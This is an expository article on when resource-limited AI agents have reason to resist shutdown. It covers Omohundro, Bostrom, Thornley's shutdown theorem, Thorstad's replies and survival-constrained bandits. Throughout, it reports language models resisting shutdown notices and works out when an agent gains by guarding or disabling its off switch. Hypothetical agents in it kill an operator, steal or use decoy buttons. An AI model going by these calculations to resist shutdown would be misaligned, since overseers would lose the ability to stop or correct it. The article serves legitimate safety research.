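# Self-continuation in AI agents with limited computation and resources

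## The question and the ideas it rests on

Self-continuation is behaviour that keeps an agent in operation. An agent here is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or a language model with access to a computer's files. A well-known argument holds that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to stay in operation, because a stopped agent achieves nothing more. Its proponents mostly had in mind very powerful agents with plenty of computing power and the ability to plan far ahead. For real agents, computation takes time, energy or money. They plan only a limited way ahead, they can run out of the resources they need to operate, and they represent themselves roughly or not at all. The question is how far the argument holds under those conditions.

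### The classic argument

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Stephen Omohundro (2008) expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have several "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They include self-protection, self-improvement and the acquisition of resources. His running example is a robot built to play chess. Nobody programs it to protect itself, but it can't play chess if it is unplugged, so futures in which it is unplugged score very badly by the robot's goal, and actions that make them less likely score better. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to a single if-then statement about chess and added that the same logic covers almost any simple goal.

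Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, lists several forms the drive can take, including tougher hardware, redundant storage, defences against intrusion, and copies in distant places. He also argues that a robot whose only goal is chess has a motive to kill the roboticist if it predicts that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, since nothing in that goal counts against murder.

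The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case more cautiously in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His "instrumental convergence thesis" is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because those aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He applies this to survival by considering an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future. In many scenarios, the agent can make that goal more likely by acting later, so it has a reason now to try to still be around then. Bostrom claims only that agents would care about their survival "to some degree", and "under a fairly wide range of conditions".

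Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like those people feel. He points out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The comparison is also apt because people put off their tax returns, forget them and fill them in wrongly, though Bostrom does not pursue this point.

### What the argument takes for granted

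Four things have to be true before the argument yields any action, and its authors state them only in part.

The agent must foresee that something may stop it. In his 2008 paper, which a Polish journal reprinted in translation as Omohundro (2024), Omohundro assumes that any sophisticated AI can at least look ahead and predict the consequences of its actions. An ordinary chess engine may calculate a forced win many moves ahead, but it models only the game, so it cannot foresee being unplugged. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, takes Omohundro to be describing AIs of the kind that already exist. Read that way, his argument fails for the chess engine. It is stronger for the robot he describes, whose model of the world includes the roboticist and the plug.

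The agent must also value what happens after the moment of stopping, and its own presence must affect what happens then. Bostrom includes the first condition in his premise. A program that values only the result of the current game has no reason to keep running after the game ends. Designers might therefore put a time limit into the goal, but Omohundro warns that unless they do so very carefully, the system will have a motive to build helpers, or use outside agents, that have no such limit. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a case where the second condition fails. Two AIs have the same goal, and the weaker one may conclude that it should destroy itself and leave the work to the stronger. Omohundro grants that the drives do not apply to some "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, though he considers these irrelevant to most real systems.

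Next, the agent needs some action that changes its chance of being stopped. If the only switch is in a locked room that the robot cannot enter or influence, foresight and a long-term goal will not help it avoid being stopped.

Finally, self-protection has to be worth the effort. A chess robot that spends time guarding its plug plays fewer games, so guarding is worthwhile only below some threshold of time and resources, which the classic statements do not work out. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, goes directly from the very low value of being off to the prediction that the robot "will act strongly" to prevent it. That inference is safe if protection takes almost no resources, or if the agent is so capable that everything is easy for it, but for other agents it needs an argument.

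### Means and ends, reasons and attempts

The chess robot is an example of instrumental self-continuation, which is acting to stay in operation because that helps achieve some other goal. Terminal self-continuation is acting to stay in operation because continuing is itself the goal. An example is a simulated creature that scores one point for every moment it remains running and nothing for anything else. Bostrom observes that humans often seem to value their own survival for its own sake, and that designers can build artificial agents that do not.

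The two agents can look identical from the outside, since both may block the off switch. An offer to replace them would reveal the difference. If an engineer proposes to scrap the chess robot and install a better player with the same goal, the robot has no reason to object, provided it trusts the offer and its reason for continuing is purely instrumental. The creature that scores points for its own running time does have a reason to object, because it can't score any more points once it is replaced.

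Bostrom and Omohundro disagree slightly about whether an agent that can be copied has reason to protect each copy. Bostrom argues that software agents can easily switch bodies or make exact duplicates, so preserving one particular copy need not matter much to them, though they still have reason to preserve their goal. Omohundro agrees that copies make the loss of any one of them less serious, but expects each copy still to protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. The disagreement is about how far an agent can trust its copies, which depends on how much it knows about itself and them.

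When reading evidence, it also matters that an agent can have a reason to continue without acting on it, and can try to continue and fail. An agent has a reason to continue when, in its circumstances, its goal would go better if it kept running. An attempt is a protective action, meaning any action in which the agent gives something up to lower its chance of being stopped.

In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) writes that the argument for self-preservation implies only that a capable AI system may have grounds for staying switched on when that serves the goal it was given, not that every system will protect itself. Chin also reviews shutdown experiments on language models, in which researchers who saw the models resist shutdown still doubted that the models could plan well enough to carry out a meaningful strategy of self-preservation. Resisting shutdown also doesn't prove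 that a model reasoned its way to doing so. Chin reports that training that mainly rewards correct final answers may teach a model to work around whatever stands between it and the answer.

### States, actions and rewards

Researchers make these ideas precise with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of sequential choices. At each step the world is in some state, which includes everything relevant to what happens next, such as how full the battery is, whether an opponent is waiting and whether the power is on. The agent takes an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good that step was. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

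Comparing policies under uncertainty requires expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* uses the example of a bet that loses €10 or wins €20 with equal chances. Its expected value is €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected value falls to zero. In a process with many steps, the expected value of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards. Later rewards are usually shrunk by a discount factor, which is the weight, from 0 to 1, of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now.

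A small calculation shows the classic argument at work. Let the chess robot earn a reward of 1 for each day it plays. Every night there is a 10 per cent chance that the operator turns it off for good, after which it earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95, the value V of being on satisfies

V = 1 + 0.95 × 0.9 × V

The 1 is today's reward, and the rest is the discounted value of being on tomorrow, multiplied by the chance that the robot is still on. Being off is worth 0. Solving gives V ≈ 6.9. If the operator never turned the robot off, the 0.9 would become 1 and V would be 20. Although the robot gets no reward for survival itself, it can increase its expected total reward by reducing the nightly risk, as long as doing so gives up less reward than the lower risk adds.

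This model shows all four assumptions. It includes the off state and counts later rewards, and an available action must be able to change the 10 per cent and gain more than it gives up. If the discount factor is 0, V equals 1 whether or not the operator is a threat. If the off state is left out, the robot computes a value of 20 until the night it stops.

The standard theory also leaves out the computation needed to list the states, estimate the probabilities and solve the equation. The chess robot's problem takes only one line of algebra, but a realistic problem may have more states than any computer could list.

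### Bounded rationality and four limits

In 1955 the social scientist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, questioned the economists' picture of a chooser who knows the options, has stable preferences and can compute which option is best. He proposed replacing it with a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. He later named this bounded rationality, and the term now covers choice under limits on time, information or computing power. In one of his examples, a house seller receives offers one after another and takes the first that reaches an acceptable price. In another, on chess, he estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking for clearly won positions and then for a move that leads to one, he cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than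 100 in each of two test positions. He also noted that part of an agent's environment may lie inside the agent itself, since its speed and computing capacity constrain its choices just as outside obstacles do.

In his 2008 paper, Omohundro concedes that fully rational behaviour will usually require too much computation, and that real systems will approximate it by using their computing resources where they matter most. But he does not apply this point when he discusses self-protection. He leaves open whether thinking about the off switch is one of the places where computation matters most. The answer may well differ from one agent to another, and four limits affect it.

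Thinking takes time and computation. An essay on Edge notes that deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is not much use if the decision takes more than a few seconds. The essay proposes bounded optimality, a standard that applies to the program making the choices instead of to each choice. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) gives an example in which someone shows you a number and asks whether it is prime. A right answer wins $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and saying "pass" earns $1. Without a computer, many people would sensibly pass on all but the easy numbers, even though they could in principle work out the answer for any number. Similarly, an agent might do best never to work out whether anyone is about to stop it.

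An agent may also plan only a short way ahead. A driver who thinks no further than tonight will skip the oil change, because the engine will last until then. The planning horizon is the number of future steps an agent counts when it compares actions. A shutdown beyond that horizon does not affect the comparison, however large the loss it would cause.

Theorists use the term "survival constraint" for a rule that ends an agent's run once its stock of a resource reaches zero. For example, a market trader may make money on an average day and still go out of business after one bad week, because the stall closes when the cash is gone. Under such a constraint, an agent's own ordinary choices about what to spend and what to risk may threaten its survival, even with no operator or off switch involved.

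An agent's self-model, the part of its world model that represents the agent itself, may also be incomplete. For example, a home energy controller might have a map of every heater, lamp and socket in the house, but not of the circuit that powers the controller. It might then cut its own power to save electricity. Omohundro expects advanced systems to fill such gaps, because a system needs a precise model of its current design before it can redesign itself. But building that model takes computation, which is also limited.

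Metareasoning is the study of how an agent should decide what to think about, and for how long, before acting. It is the body of theory that deals most directly with thinking that uses up resources, but it was not written about self-preservation. Halpern and colleagues, for example, use the fact that computation takes resources to explain why people give too much weight to first impressions. Some of the theory's predictions about self-continuation therefore have to be derived, by treating "is anything about to stop me, and what could I do about it?" as one more question that an agent can spend resources thinking about. The word "derived" marks each such prediction below.

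## When staying in operation is worth its cost

The states, actions and rewards of a Markov decision process are enough to work out when protection is worth what an agent gives up for it.

Suppose an agent can spend the current step either working or protecting itself. If it works, someone will stop it at the end of the step with probability p. If it protects itself, that probability falls to q, but the protection costs an amount c of reward. Let r be the reward for an ordinary step of work, V_on the expected reward from all later steps if the agent is still running, and V_off the value, by the agent's own goal, of whatever happens if it is not. The two choices then have these values:

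Working: r + (1 − p) × V_on + p × V_off

Protecting: r − c + (1 − q) × V_on + q × V_off

Protecting has the higher value exactly when

(p − q) × (V_on − V_off) > c

Under the threshold condition, an agent should protect itself if the reduction in its chance of being stopped, times the difference between the value of staying on (V_on) and the value of being off (V_off), exceeds the cost of protection. The classic argument is mainly that V_on is greater than V_off. When protection has a cost, the difference must also be large enough, and the protection effective enough, to outweigh that cost.

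### A ten-step example

An agent has ten steps left and earns 1 for each step it works. There is a 0.3 chance that its operator will permanently switch it off after the current step, and no threat after that. The agent can spend the current step on protection, which removes the threat but earns nothing.

If the agent works now, it earns 1 and has a 0.7 chance of earning 9 more, for an expected total of 1 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.3. Protecting yields 9. In terms of the threshold condition, protecting gives up 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7.

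The answer changes as the task nears its end:

| Steps left | Working yields | Protecting yields |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 9 |

Protection is worthwhile only with at least five steps left. With four, the agent does better to work and accept the risk, although its goal is the same. The protection must also be effective enough. With ten steps left, an action that costs 1 is worth taking only if it lowers the risk by more than one ninth, or about 11 percentage points.

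When threats recur, the value of protection also depends on how long it lasts. The chess robot in the earlier calculation faced a 10 per cent risk every night, and the value of being on was about 6.9 days of play. Guarding the plug for one night saves 0.1 × 0.95 × 6.9, or about 0.66 of a day's reward, so the robot should stand guard only if that takes less time than it saves. A lock that ended the risk permanently would raise the value of being on from 6.9 to 20, so the robot would benefit even if it gave up as much as 13 days of play to get one. An agent that never takes small precautions may therefore still have a strong reason to disable the switch once.

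### Looking less far ahead

A discount factor below 1 reduces V_on. At 0.7, the nine later steps in the example are worth 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7⁹, or about 2.24. The expected loss is then 0.3 × 2.24 = 0.67, and protection is no longer worthwhile. At 0.8, the later steps are worth 3.46 and the expected loss is 1.04, so protection is just worthwhile. The break-even discount factor is about 0.79. At 0.7, no number of extra steps would make protection worthwhile, because the discounted sum never rises above 2.33.

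In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) prove a more general result with a similar limit. They compare the many reward functions an agent could have after training, and show that swapping two rewards can turn a goal that favours shutdown into one that opposes it, but only if the discount factor is high enough.

A depth-limited search ignores rewards beyond a fixed number of steps, whereas discounting shrinks later rewards gradually. The search lists the actions available now, the possible outcomes of each, the actions available after those, and so on up to the limit. It adds up the rewards along each path, weights them by probability and picks the first action of the best plan. Programmers limit the depth because the work grows exponentially with each added step. With three options at each step, there are 243 sequences of five actions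 and 59,049 sequences of ten.

Suppose the agent in the example has ten steps left but searches only four deep. It computes a value of 3.1 for working and 3 for protecting itself, so it works. If it searched five deep, it would protect itself. Working is a mistake by the standard of its own goal, since protecting itself would earn it 1.7 more on average. It would not be a mistake for an agent that had only four steps left. An observer who sees both agents ignore the off switch can't tell which one had reason to protect itself.

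Many planners avoid this kind of mistake by adding a learned estimate of the total reward the agent can expect from the state where the search ends. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) treats a plain fixed-horizon planner as the special case in which this estimate is zero for every state. Suppose the agent searches only one step ahead but has learned from earlier runs that being on with nine steps left is worth 9 and being off is worth 0. It computes 7.3 for working and 9 for protecting, just as a full search would, and protects itself.

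A short search depth is weak evidence that an agent will ignore threats to its operation. The agent can still take the distant future into account through its estimate of value beyond the search, which summarises runs much longer than any search. *Planning with a Receding Horizon for Manipulation in Clutter* (2018), a paper on robots that handle objects in crowded spaces, describes how a robot that plans all the way to its goal makes no use of the estimate, while one that does not search at all depends on it entirely.

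The estimate may also be wrong. An agent that was never switched off during training has no experience of the off state, so it could assign that state almost any value. If it assigns 9 to both on and off, it has no reason to protect itself from being switched off. If it assigns 3 to being on when the true value is 9, the expected loss is 0.9 and the agent works. Deeper search makes such errors matter less. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* bounds the improvement by a factor that depends on the discount factor and the depth. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a depth of five, for example, dependence on errors in the estimate falls to about 41 per cent or less of its level at a depth of one. But the planner then relies more on its model of the world, which helps only if the model represents the off switch correctly.

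### Replacement and the value of being off

The example has so far set V_off to zero, as if all work stopped when the agent did. In practice, an operator who retires a machine often installs another. Suppose a successor would do 70 per cent of the lost work. Then V_off is 6.3, the difference between on and off is 2.7, and the expected loss falls to 0.3 × 2.7 = 0.81. Working now yields 9.19 and protecting itself yields 9, so the agent should keep working and accept the risk. The incentive to protect itself disappears once the successor would do more than about 63 per cent of the work.

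But if the agent thinks there is only an even chance that the operator will install the successor, V_off drops to 3.15, the expected loss rises to about 1.76, and protection is worthwhile again. The agent would need to be about 90 per cent sure of the replacement before it stopped protecting itself. As long as its goal concerns only the work, it makes no difference here whether the agent regards an updated version of its own program as a successor or as itself.

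David Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports a test by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team used three language models in a set-up where models had kept working despite a shutdown notice. The resistance disappeared when the researchers explained that a more capable system would replace the models, as the calculation predicts for an agent that cares only about the work. But it also disappeared when they explained how to comply, without mentioning a successor, so the models may have been responding to clearer instructions.

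An agent can even expect less reward from staying on than from being switched off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a model by Martin and colleagues in which every reward is negative except in the shutdown state, where it is zero. An optimal agent that knows this heads straight for shutdown. If the agent in the ten-step example lost 1 per step instead of earning it, it would accept a one-time loss of up to 6.3 to raise its chance of being switched off from 0.3 to 1. The 2024 paper points out that such an agent is fairly safe but not much use, because it switches itself off instead of doing its job.

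### Thornley's shutdown theorem

The threshold condition assumes an agent that maximises a sum of rewards. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) gets a similar result from weaker assumptions. He considers an agent that believes people will press its shutdown button with some probability. The agent can leave the button alone, lower that probability by trying to prevent the press, or raise it by trying to cause the press. These actions take no effort or resources, and they affect the future only through whether someone presses the button.

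The theorem has six conditions. In its terms, a lottery is a set of possible futures with a probability attached to each.

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what other options it has.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step after each action and outcome, and it judges its present actions by those predictions.
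- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent does not care, for its own sake, whether it tried to interfere with the button.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between prospects that the agent ranks equally makes no difference to it.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
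- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.

Thornley proves that an agent meeting all six conditions will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers the future in which the button stays unpressed, and to cause the press if it prefers the other future. By Backward Induction, the agent sees its three actions as different mixtures of the same two futures. The two indifference conditions and Transitivity ensure that interfering with the button does not change how the futures compare. By Better Chances, the agent then chooses whichever action makes its preferred future most likely. Because c is zero in this setting, even a tiny preference is enough to make the agent interfere.

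Thornley's next theorem suggests that an agent will rarely lack a preference about the button if it also satisfies Completeness, which means that whenever it has no preference between two lotteries, it regards them as exactly equal. His example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long run, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to interfere if it can.

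Thornley then considers cases where an agent must give something up to prevent its shutdown. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and sees no value in an extra step that produces no facts. Thornley shows that it would also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. More patient agents would give up more. Designers could train an agent to be impatient by discounting its rewards, but Thornley warns that any impatience also makes it less useful. The ten-step example has the same trade-off. A discount factor of 0.7 removes the incentive to protect, but it also makes the agent prefer 1 unit of reward now to 2 units two steps later.

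### What happens when someone asks the agent to stop

Thorstad disputes the use of such results as evidence that people would struggle to shut down an AI system even when its actions were leading to catastrophe, but he does not challenge the proof itself. He argues that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. He compares this agent to a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog prefers eating it to dropping it, but once its owner tells it to drop the thing, it prefers to obey.

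Thorstad argues that a request to stop can change an agent's behaviour in two ways. First, the request is evidence that something is wrong, so the agent should think it more likely that carrying on will end badly. Second, the request becomes part of the history that the agent evaluates. An agent that cares about people's wishes will see a difference between leaving a shutdown button alone and interfering with it after someone has asked the agent to stop, so it no longer satisfies Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

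Suppose the agent in the ten-step example takes a shutdown request to mean that there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster if it keeps running, and its goal counts the disaster as a loss of 100. V_on falls from 9 to −1, so the agent should want to be off. But the request also makes shutdown more likely, which can make protection against it more worthwhile. If the disaster counts as a loss of only 60, V_on is 3. Protection would not be worthwhile at the original shutdown risk of 0.3, but if the request raises that risk to 0.9, the expected loss from shutdown is 2.7 and protection is worthwhile again. A request reliably removes the incentive for protection only if it makes being on look no better than being off.

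Thorstad's point is close to an older proposal in which a robot tries to serve a person whose preferences it does not fully know, and so treats the person's instructions as information about those preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends this approach by attaching a yes-or-no shutdown instruction to every act. It requires that whenever shutting down is the right act, blocking the shutdown is a worse choice for the robot.

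Thorstad accepts that the objection does not help with an agent whose goal ignores both the disaster and people's wishes. He asks those who worry about catastrophe to argue that AI systems will be like that, instead of assuming it. Thornley's 2024 paper contains part of an answer. Developers could train an agent not to interfere with its button, but the agent might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training, and a powerful agent could find others, such as misleading arguments or a decoy button. The aversion might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity. Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this aversion separately only if the agent were already inclined to ignore requests. He also thinks an agent that sometimes fails to do what people want is very different from one that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. This seems right about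 the theorem, which leaves open the empirical question of how often agents will care about requests.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley's own solution, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to give up Completeness by training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent might prefer the run with more paperclips when two runs are equally long, but it would have no preference between a long run and a short one, however many paperclips each contained. Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, explains that these gaps are necessary because an agent with complete preferences would strictly prefer some runs to others that end at a different time, and so would have a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

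Thornley illustrates the effect with an agent that makes paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip now and has a 0.1 chance of surviving to make two more, for an expected total of 1.2. If it resists, it makes none now but has a 0.9 chance of making two later, for an expected total of 1.8. An agent that maximises the expected total resists. Thornley's agent instead compares the options separately for each length of run. In a short run, allowing shutdown gives one paperclip and resisting gives none. In a long run, allowing gives three and resisting gives two. Allowing is better both times, so the agent allows shutdown. In effect, it ignores the left-hand side of the threshold condition, so it does not protect itself if that means giving up anything at all. Thornley argues that resistance nearly always uses something up, if only time, energy or computation. One exception is an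 agent that builds its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient spot, and so blocks the button without giving anything up.

Thorstad objects that making agents safe in this way worsens their performance. He compares their reasoning to that of a tax dodger who argues that he will be richer if he doesn't pay, whether or not he ends up in jail. The tax dodger overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. Thorstad also gives the example of a simple grid game with two coins and a button that extends the game from two steps to five. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. An agent trained as Thornley suggests chooses at random between the short game and the long one, and would do so even if the long one contained thousands of coins.

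In 2025, Thornley discussed a case with the same structure. Someone offers to protect your parked car for $10. Whether the windscreen ends up smashed or intact, you would rather have kept the $10. You should still pay, because you prefer being $10 poorer with an intact windscreen to keeping the money and having a smashed one. Thornley's agent has no such preference for a long run over a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This answers the objection that the agent reasons badly, but not the objection that it loses coins.

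Thornley admits that the loss can be large. In one of his examples, an agent that makes money for its user can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it works, it will almost certainly stay on and earn another $100, while if it steals, it will almost certainly be shut down before then. The agent steals, even though the expected totals are $100 for working and $3 for stealing. He answers that people can then shut it down without a struggle and retrain it to care about not stealing. That is a good answer when the mistake is visible and reversible, but it doesn't help when a longer run would simply have been more useful.

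*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested the training method, which gives an agent less reward if it keeps choosing runs of the same length. It also tested four language models in situations unlike those in training, where the models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. The share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than in models fine-tuned on a conventional reward. The difference was 17 to 27 points in a follow-up test where the expected gain from influencing shutdown was low. The training weakened the behaviour, but the models did not become like the agents in Thornley's proofs, which would never give anything up to influence shutdown.

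### Which conditions a limited agent fails

Some agents are never in the situation that Thornley's theorem describes. His example is MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, which does not know that people could shut it down and could not stop them from doing so. The probabilities in the theorem are the agent's own beliefs, and an agent that does not know about the shutdown button does not expect any of its actions to affect whether the button is pressed.

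Limited foresight most directly threatens the Backward Induction condition. Thornley doubts that a useful agent could fail this condition, since it requires thinking only one step ahead. But an agent can look far ahead in its task without considering its off switch at all, as a chess engine does. Even an agent that predicts the switch will be pressed needs a reason to prefer either shutdown or staying on. A planner that counts only the current step's reward, with no learned estimate of later rewards, values both outcomes equally, so the theorem doesn't predict what it will do.

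When protection requires no sacrifice, a planner needs only a little more foresight to choose it. In the ten-step example, a planner that counts two steps expects to lose 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 if it leaves the threat alone, so it will take any protective action that gives up less than that. As a planner's foresight shortens, it stops taking protective actions that require a large sacrifice well before it stops taking those that require a small one.

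Other conditions can fail for more ordinary reasons. An agent that compares only the few options it thinks of may rank them differently when the list changes, which violates Option Set Independence. An agent that rounds probabilities to the nearest tenth treats a 0.32 risk and a 0.28 risk as the same, so Better Chances fails for small reductions in risk. Thornley also assumes that an agent never picks an option it ranks below another available one. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a preference may only make them more likely to pick the option they prefer.

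Limits can also make an agent more likely to protect itself. Thorstad's argument depends on the agent inferring that a request to stop may be a sign of danger. A less capable agent might miss this and see only a higher chance of shutdown. In the ten-step example, if the risk of shutdown rises from 0.3 to 0.9 and V_on stays at 9, the most value the agent should be willing to give up for complete protection rises from 2.7 to 8.1.

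## Choices made when resources can run out

In the ten-step example, the agent could remove an operator's threat by spending one step on protection. Under a survival constraint, the run ends when a resource runs out, and the agent can protect itself only by working differently. A shortage of money, energy or goodwill can make it more careful or more reckless.

### Gambler's ruin

Probability theorists have studied a simple version of this problem, known as gambler's ruin, for centuries. A gambler bets £1 at a time and stops only when the money is gone. If the odds are even or worse, the gambler will eventually go broke with probability 1. If each bet wins with a probability p above one half, the chance of ever going broke from a starting sum of B pounds is

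((1 − p) / p)^B

If a gambler wins each £1 bet with probability p = 0.6, the chance of eventually going broke is 67 per cent starting from £1, 13 per cent from £5 and under 2 per cent from £10. A gambler with favourable odds is therefore in most danger at the start, when a short run of losses can end the game.

A gambler trying to reach a target on a small budget should bet cautiously when the odds are favourable and boldly when they are not. Suppose the gambler has £5, needs £10 and wins 60 per cent of bets. Betting £1 at a time reaches £10 about 88 per cent of the time, while staking all £5 at once succeeds only 60 per cent of the time. If the gambler wins only 40 per cent of bets, betting £1 at a time succeeds about 12 per cent of the time, while staking it all succeeds 40 per cent of the time.

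### Staying in the game and earning the most

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs it can learn only by trying them. In *The Survival Bandit Problem*, Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) studied a version that stops once losses have used up a starting budget. Their main example is a clinical trial of two medicines, where an ethics committee decides in advance how much harm would end the trial. An agent in an ordinary bandit problem can experiment early and make up the losses later, but in this version a few bad experiments may end the run, so the agent has to favour options that look good from the start.

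The option most likely to keep the agent going may not be the one with the highest average reward. Riou and colleagues show that when each round gives a reward of +1 (a win), 0 or −1 (a loss), the chance of survival depends on the ratio of wins to losses, while the average reward depends on the difference between them. Suppose a steady option wins 20 per cent of the time and loses 5 per cent of the time, while a volatile option wins 60 per cent of the time and loses 40 per cent. The volatile option has the higher average reward, 0.20 per round against 0.15. But an agent that starts with a budget of 1 and always chooses the volatile option has a 67 per cent chance of eventually running out, compared with 25 per cent for the steady option. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent gains about 113 on average with the steady option and about 67 with the volatile one.

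With a budget of 10, the volatile option has a less than 2 per cent chance of ruin, and its higher average makes it the better choice for a long run. Riou and colleagues conclude that a good policy maximises the chance of survival first, then reward once the danger has passed. If no round can lose more than 1, ruin is impossible once the budget exceeds the number of rounds left. An agent that doesn't know when the run will end cannot check this, so it has to stay cautious throughout.

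Caution of this kind is instrumental self-continuation, since the agent gives up some reward now only to avoid losing the later rounds.

### A budget that cannot go below zero

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, extended the survival bandit to a wider range of rewards, and to agents that already know how likely each outcome is. Their agent tries to maximise its expected total reward over a fixed number of rounds. Its budget b changes by the reward R it receives in each round, but cannot fall below zero:

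new b = b + max(−b, R)

If the budget reaches zero, the run ends and the agent earns nothing more. An agent with a budget of 10 that would otherwise lose 100 therefore loses only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call max(−b, R) the clipped reward, where b is the remaining budget and R is the original reward, and set it to zero once the budget is gone. They compare the effect to limited liability, the legal rule that shareholders of a failed company can lose no more than they invested.

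The value of having budget b with several rounds to go is then the sum of two terms:

value(b) = expected clipped reward this round + expected value of the later rounds

Later rounds count only if the budget is still above zero. The limited-liability term understates large losses, which favours risky choices. The survival term counts all the later rewards the agent would lose if it were ruined, which favours safe choices. Both effects follow from the rule that stops the run, not from any preference for risk or aversion to ending built into the agent.

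Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate this with an AI assistant whose budget is a user's accumulated satisfaction. If satisfaction falls to zero, the user ends the conversation. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give a very detailed one that usually pleases the user but occasionally goes badly wrong.

| Choice | Possible rewards | Average reward | Average clipped reward with a budget of 10 |
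|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%), −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%), −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

Without the survival constraint, the moderate answer is best. With a budget of 10 and one round left, the assistant chooses the extreme answer, because it can lose only 10 whether the penalty is 100 or 20, and the extreme answer goes wrong half as often. It makes the same choice in the last round with any budget below 50. Above 50, the moderate answer is better again because the assistant has more to lose.

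At a budget of 10, the extreme answer is also less likely than the moderate one to end the conversation. The example therefore shows limited liability favouring a more damaging loss. It does not show the assistant giving up safety for a higher reward, except in comparison with asking for more detail.

A second example, with two coins, separates the two effects better. A silver coin always pays $1. A gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal chances, so it pays nothing on average. An agent that could go into debt would never flip the gold coin. But an agent with $1 can lose only $1, so flipping the gold coin gains it 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = $4.50 on average. Over three rounds, if the agent makes the best choices after the first flip, starting with gold leads to an average final budget of $6.88 and starting with silver leads to $6.50. The agent should therefore flip the gold coin first, even though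 this carries a 50 per cent chance of immediate ruin.

With ten rounds to play, the agent should start with silver. Flipping silver every time guarantees it $11, whereas starting with gold gives at best a 50 per cent chance of $20, or $10 on average. The extra rounds make survival worth more than the cap on losses.

### When agents play safe and when they gamble

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that with a large enough budget, neither effect matters and the agent picks the action with the highest average reward (their Lemma 1). A budget is always large enough if it exceeds the biggest possible loss in one round multiplied by the number of rounds left, because the agent then can't run out. Smaller budgets are often enough too, as in the last round of the assistant example, where any budget above 50 is sufficient.

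Theorem 1 gives a condition under which an agent picks the action most likely to get it through the current round. Suppose that, at every budget up to some level, one action beats all others by at least β in its chance of surviving the round. Let ε be the most clipped reward that the agent gives up this round by choosing it. Let v_max and v_min be the highest and lowest values of the remaining rounds across all positive budgets. The agent chooses the safe action if

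β ≥ (ε + v_max − v_min) / v_max

If the later rounds were worth the same at every budget, this would reduce to β × v_max ≥ ε, the threshold condition for an agent that assigns zero value to being off. The extra term is there because a risky action may leave the agent with a larger budget, which helps it in later rounds.

With a budget of 20, for example, an assistant that asks for more detail instead of giving the extreme answer gives up 7.5 of clipped reward but avoids a 5 per cent chance of ending the conversation. If each later round is worth about 7, asking is worthwhile when at least about 22 rounds remain. With a lower budget, more rounds must remain. An assistant that starts with 1 has to ask 20 questions before it can survive a loss of 20, while two successful extreme answers would get it there much sooner. In the policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed, the assistant stops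 taking this gamble somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

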